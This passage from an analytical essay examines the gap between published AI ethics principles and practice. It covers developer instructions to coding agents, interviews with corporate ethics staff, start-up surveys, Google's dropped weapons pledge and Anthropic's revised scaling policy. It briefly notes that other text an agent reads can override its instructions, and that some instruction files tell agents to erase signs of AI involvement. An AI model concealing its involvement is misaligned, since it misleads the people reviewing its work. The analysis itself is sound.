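| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit how many changes the agent sends to volunteer reviewers |

An instruction that matches a published principle need not come from an ethical motive. A developer who tells an agent to keep passwords out of shared code may be thinking only of hackers. One project blocks a command because it had "caused work loss multiple times". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the instructions may simply be good engineering. The motive makes no difference to a user whose data stay private, but it matters when judging whether published principles changed developers' conduct, because developers had reasons to protect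 passwords long before governments wrote AI guidelines.

The researchers also read 702 samples closely to see whom the instructions mentioned. Developers, maintainers or members of the project's community appeared in 57 per cent, and users of the finished software or society at large in only 20 per cent. None of the 93 files they examined on fairness dealt with discrimination or bias. This may partly reflect the kind of software people share publicly. A program that converts file formats doesn't assess job applicants, while a company that sells hiring software will probably keep its configuration files private.

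Even the most common principle, accountability, appeared in a narrow form. Of the 95 files that covered it, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, and only 15 called for a review of the output. Someone who approves a change in advance may know little about its effects. Some instructions worked against a principle. Fifteen files covered crediting AI for its contributions, and six of those included instructions to remove any sign of the agent's involvement.

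Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions. Agents may not always do so, because they also read a great deal of other text, some of which may override the instructions. Developers can also restrict an agent through permission settings or hooks, which are programs that run automatically and can block an action. These and other structured files made up only 1.4 per cent of the files with ethics-related content, though the language models may have missed rules written as code.

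The screening firm could give its agent a written instruction to compare selection rates by age before every release, or it could install a hook that blocks each release until the comparison has run. Like the gates in Catapang's framework, the hook would be harder to ignore than the instruction, but the firm would still have to decide how large a difference was unacceptable.

Researchers can test written instructions on agents far more easily than codes on people. They could give agents 400 hiring tasks with an instruction about discrimination and 400 without it, then compare the models the agents built. With that many tasks, they would usually detect the ten-point effect that the ACM experiment would probably have missed.

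## Whether company principles change products

An engineer can follow every written instruction and still have no say in whether a product goes on sale. Suppose the screening firm's ethics officer finds, three weeks before launch, that the model misses twice as many suitable older applicants as younger ones. Retraining it on a better definition of suitability would take two months. The product manager has a target to launch this quarter, and the officer can recommend a delay but cannot order one. Unless somebody with authority acts on the finding, the firm's promise of fairness will not change the model customers get.

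Researchers use the term "principle-practice gap" for the difference between what guidelines recommend and what development teams do. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) offered five explanations for the gap, including divisions between disciplines and an excess of tools, and proposed a broad impact assessment as a remedy. Other researchers have studied the gap by asking the people whose job is to close it.

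### Who can delay a launch

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. The interviews took place between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were mostly engineers, product managers and researchers. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses, and 18 worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

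The study built on research published in 2023 by Ali and colleagues, who called such staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for their work inside the company. Ali's group found that a company's ethical principles and structures were only loosely connected to its products. Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to know where the connection failed. The table compares what they heard with what the screening firm would need.

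| What has to happen | At the screening firm | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Someone owns the problem | A named person answers for the model's fairness | Ethics teams had no product of their own and had to look for teams willing to work with them |
| That person can examine the product | The ethics officer tests the version customers will use | One team had to write its own scripts to collect a product's output, because the product team gave it no realistic access |
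| Someone measures the harm | The officer compares error rates by age | Ethics teams often managed this, and some built fairness measures into the company's ordinary testing software |
| The company rewards a good result | The product manager's targets include the error rates | Product teams worked to targets of two weeks to three months, and ethics was seldom among them |
| Someone can delay the launch | The officer or a director can say no | The product team usually decided, unless a lawyer or a senior executive stepped in |

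Principles most often failed to change products after a team had measured a harm, when it had to decide whether to act. Measuring a harm takes a product team almost no effort, but reducing it may take months or mean removing a feature that customers like. At a company that already had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, one scientist joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

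Another interviewee said that product teams nearly always thought about ethics at the end. The interviewee had therefore stopped spending much time on slow remedies, such as collecting new data, and focused on ones that teams could still apply. Late review thus limits what ethics staff recommend as well as what teams accept. It also makes the staff's influence hard to measure, because a record of accepted recommendations leaves out the ones they never made.

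At some companies, release reviews began as optional, and ethics staff had to persuade teams to take part. With support from senior managers, the reviews later became compulsory, like those for privacy and security. Product teams then knew a review was coming, so they had to do some work on possible harms earlier. But reviewers still gave lower priority to improvements that would take a long time, which are often the ones that change the data or the model itself.

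The most effective argument was a legal one. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road" if fairness made the product perform worse and there was no near-term legal risk. Ethics staff responded by presenting their concerns as legal risks or product faults. This got things done but narrowed the work. Some teams shifted from explaining decisions to users toward preparing documents for regulators, and problems that affected only a small group of users were hard to justify. At the screening firm, the ethics officer could cite discrimination law to get the age gap fixed, but would have much more trouble getting two weeks of an engineer's time for clearer rejection letters.

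Ethics staff did change some products. One ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests and answers in a new generative AI product, but the product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and easy to sell. In the end, the product team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Crises also temporarily gave ethics staff more power. One engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during periods such as elections and public unrest, and the work grew into a wider project after the emergency.

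Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview the product managers who had turned down the ethics staff's advice, or the legal and policy staff, who seem to have had more influence. Many interviewees said they knew little about how product teams reached a decision, so the study cannot show how often those teams followed the advice. The timing may also have affected the answers, because technology companies were cutting staff that year and several interviewees lost their jobs. Not all interviewees wanted more power. One thought that product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable, and that ethics staff should explain what was at stake.

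More recent interviews suggest that the same pressures persist. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports interviews with nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. They described weak enforcement of ethical standards and organisations that put speed first, and said that good intentions at the start of a project faded as deadlines approached. Several wanted binding rules like the EU's. Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. If law is what changes products, the balance between speed and ethics in Europe may shift once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply.

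### What start-ups gave up

Losing money because of a principle is better evidence of a company's commitment than publishing a policy. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI development*, looked for such losses among AI start-ups. They surveyed founders and other executives in early 2021 and received 225 responses, a response rate of about 6 per cent. Of the 160 firms in their main analysis, 93 had ethical principles for AI. They asked those firms what they had done because of the principles.

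| Because of its principles, the firm had | Firms | Share of the 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Dropped training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these things. Dropping data changes what a model learns, and turning down a customer changes who can use it, so the principles appear to have affected both products and sales.

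The results rely on executives' own judgement of what their principles had caused. A firm might have dropped a dataset because the law required it, then credited its principles. Firms with experience of the EU's data protection law were in fact 18 percentage points more likely to report dropping data for ethical reasons. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the losses might have happened anyway. The question also went only to firms with principles, so the survey could not show whether other firms behaved differently. If 40 per cent of those other firms had also turned customers away, simply because the founder disliked the project, the written principles would have added nothing.

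Connections with large technology companies raise a similar problem. Start-ups that shared data with one were 23 points more likely to have principles, and also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Part of the gap in lost business follows from the gap in principles, since a firm without principles cannot report acting on them. If such firms count as not having turned down business, and 40 per cent of firms with principles turn some down regardless of their partners, the expected gap is

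0.23 × 0.40 = 0.09

or 9 points of the 23. The other 14 may mean that large partners push start-ups to act on their principles. Or large companies may prefer to share data with start-ups that were already careful. Bessen and colleagues make no causal claim, and a survey taken at one moment cannot support one. Researchers could learn more by following the same start-ups for several years and comparing those that adopted principles with those that had not yet done so.

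*The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the published version of the study, also reports that firms with principles were more likely to train staff about bias, consult experts and look for more varied data. Again, the principles may not be the cause, because a conscientious founder might do all of these things and write a policy too.

*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) used a later survey, with 376 responses, to test whether investors care. Having an ethics policy had no relation to a start-up's later funding, but start-ups that gave something up to follow their policy, such as by dropping data or refusing a customer, tended to raise more. According to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 40 per cent of firms had never made such a sacrifice. The link with funding was weak for firms that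 took one voluntary step, such as hiring a more diverse team or seeking expert advice, but significant for those that took three or more. Investors may be rewarding ethical conduct, but it is just as likely that start-ups which attract money easily can afford to give some up. Investors have good reason to ignore the policy itself, because a firm can engage in ethics washing simply by copying one from a larger company's website.

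### Whether there is a gap at all

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people's professions and institutions shape which problems they recognise as ethical, and that people work out what a principle means while building something. They dispute the view, taken in the interviews and surveys above, that a company already understands a principle and then either follows or neglects it.

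Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. These systems search online advertisements, assess supply chains for forced labour, and advise people who may be victims. The field is a good test of the argument because nearly everyone in it wants to reduce exploitation. If they still build very different systems, indifference to ethics is a poor explanation.

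Privacy is the clearest example of the disagreement. One interviewee's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims, and regarded any stored information as something an abuser could find. An investigator who worked with data from the dark web saw personal information as a way to find victims, and did not accept privacy as a reason to hold back where people were suffering exploitation. Both could sign up to the principle "respect privacy" without thinking they were breaking it.

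Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can disappear:

1. **Perception.** Nobody recognises the problem. When they asked one investigator whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the investigator had almost nothing to say.
2. **Judgement.** People see the problem but put something else first. A supplier of software for checking supply chains said the company had to bring in revenue before it could do more for workers.
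3. **Action.** People want to act but can't, or they think someone else should. A researcher wanted to spend time with the future users of a forced-labour tool but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so. A developer thought ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology.
4. **Design.** The concern influences a system but doesn't last. Some tools fell out of use when the staff responsible for them left.

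Only the first of these challenges the idea of a gap. A firm that puts revenue first, or a researcher without a budget, fits the usual account quite well, and the list is mainly useful for showing that each failure needs a different remedy. The claim about perception has less support. The investigator's reply about profiling was "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry", which might mean that the problem was unfamiliar or that the investigator did not want to discuss it. It is hard to tell which from an interview.

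Institutions also can't explain everything. Another interviewee built tools for police and border agencies but worried a good deal about biased data and surveillance. Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this to the person's academic background. That is plausible, but with only 14 people who differ in many ways, a researcher can find a reasonable explanation for almost any pattern. People may also choose jobs that suit their existing views, so the investigator may have thought that way before joining the police. Following people as they move between policing and victim support would help to distinguish the effect of the job from the effect of who chooses it.

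Fourteen interviews can show that people devoted to the same cause may understand privacy in opposite ways, because a few clear examples are enough, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens. Even if Do-Ngoc and Carmel had picked their interviewees at random and half had missed a particular problem, the true share of people in the field who miss it could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 77 per cent. They actually found 11 of the 14 through professional contacts or referrals. The researchers say that they designed the sample to develop a theory, and that they did not watch anyone at work or interview survivors.

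The theory is still useful for a company that can't see why its principles have no effect. An engineer at the screening firm who treats managers' ratings as the truth about applicants sees the choice of ratings as a question about data, and has not decided to ignore fairness. Another training session on the firm's principles would probably not change this view, but a conversation with a rejected applicant might. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend lasting arrangements that let affected people influence the choice of data and categories. They also want teams to write down what they decided not to collect, because a reviewer can't see those decisions by looking only at the finished system.

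Two of their interviewees described products that an ethical concern had clearly changed. The chatbot has no user accounts, does not record internet addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly, all because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The developers of the second product, a tool for screening workers for signs of exploitation, considered adding photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Field staff supported the idea, but the team refused because it thought the pictures could endanger workers. Both teams made these choices during design, and they seem to have relied more on what they knew about the danger to users than on any published list of principles. The screening tool's developer said that working in a research institute had given the team the "luxury of time".

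### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google faced an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense to use AI to analyse drone footage. It did not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the principles ruled out building technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke international norms.

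The same protest produced both the decision on the Maven contract and the principles, so the credit for that decision belongs mainly to the people who objected rather than to the principles. Something similar may have happened in June 2020, when Microsoft, following Amazon and IBM, said it would not sell face recognition to the police. Bessen and colleagues give this as an example of large companies turning down business that conflicts with their principles. But the companies made these announcements during the George Floyd protests, when such sales would have been unusually embarrassing.

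On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained why in a blog post, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape*, 2025). They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security" (quoted in a Fortune article published a day earlier, 2025). They also said the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved since 2018 (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025).

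Many people would accept competition as a good reason to work with the armed forces of democratic countries. It explains less well why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance that violates international norms, since a democratic government should not want such surveillance. The argument that technology has changed is weaker still, because if AI can do far more than it could in 2018, a company could just as reasonably make its limits more precise as drop them.

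Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). An outsider who learned of a weapons contract could have shown that Google had broken the old commitment, but a breach of the new one is harder to show because Google itself decides what oversight is appropriate. In a letter to Google, Senator Edward Markey complained that the blog post hardly mentioned the change, and that the nearest it came was a commitment to act responsibly "throughout the development and deployment lifecycle". A company can adopt this phrase while giving up a limit that people could check, even though considering ethics throughout development sounds more thorough than a short list of bans.

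Google's removal of the pledge after nearly seven years does not prove that the pledge had no effect. Google had little reason to delete a promise that didn't restrict its business. But there is no public record of the contracts it refused, so outsiders can't tell how much the pledge restricted it.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, went further than a general principle because it attached conditions to the company's own models. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before going ahead with training or release. In effect, the company promised to pause if its safety work fell behind, whatever competitors did.

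The policy did change a product. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for some models, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate filters to meet the policy's standard. This is the company's own account, and the company had other reasons to prevent such misuse, including its reputation. Still, the change is unusually easy to trace, because the written commitment named the danger before the safeguards were introduced. The policy also made the safeguards a condition of release, which most of the ethics staff in the 2023 interviews had no power to do.

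On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which withdrew the promise to pause alone. It gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer showed that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Longer studies ended after more powerful models had already appeared.
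- **Politics.** Governments had acted slowly on safety and were giving priority to competition and growth.
- **Cost.** The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it keeps some commitments that apply if competitors do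 the same.

The argument has some force, since the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. But it assumes that Anthropic's continued work makes its competitors more careful, when it may also make them hurry. The policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Conditional promises are also weak because, if every company agrees to pause only when the others do, they can all keep their word without anyone pausing. Someone has to check what each company is doing and get them to act together, and Anthropic agrees that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would be the best solution.

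Reactions differed on how much the change weakened Anthropic's commitments. Holden Karnofsky defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so on his account the promise was never as firm as many readers thought. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on its own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

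Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they withdrew a promise, but Anthropic explained the change at length and kept the safeguards it had already built, which it says had a "reasonable" cost. It withdrew the promise whose future cost it could not predict. Two companies do not establish a rule, but ethics staff interviewed in 2023 described a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in which product teams accepted changes that were easy to make and resisted those that threatened a launch.

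Anthropic's new version requires the company to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish safety goals against which it will grade itself, though it calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". In some circumstances, outside experts appointed by Anthropic must review the risk reports and publish their criticism. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models was yet capable enough to require this review.
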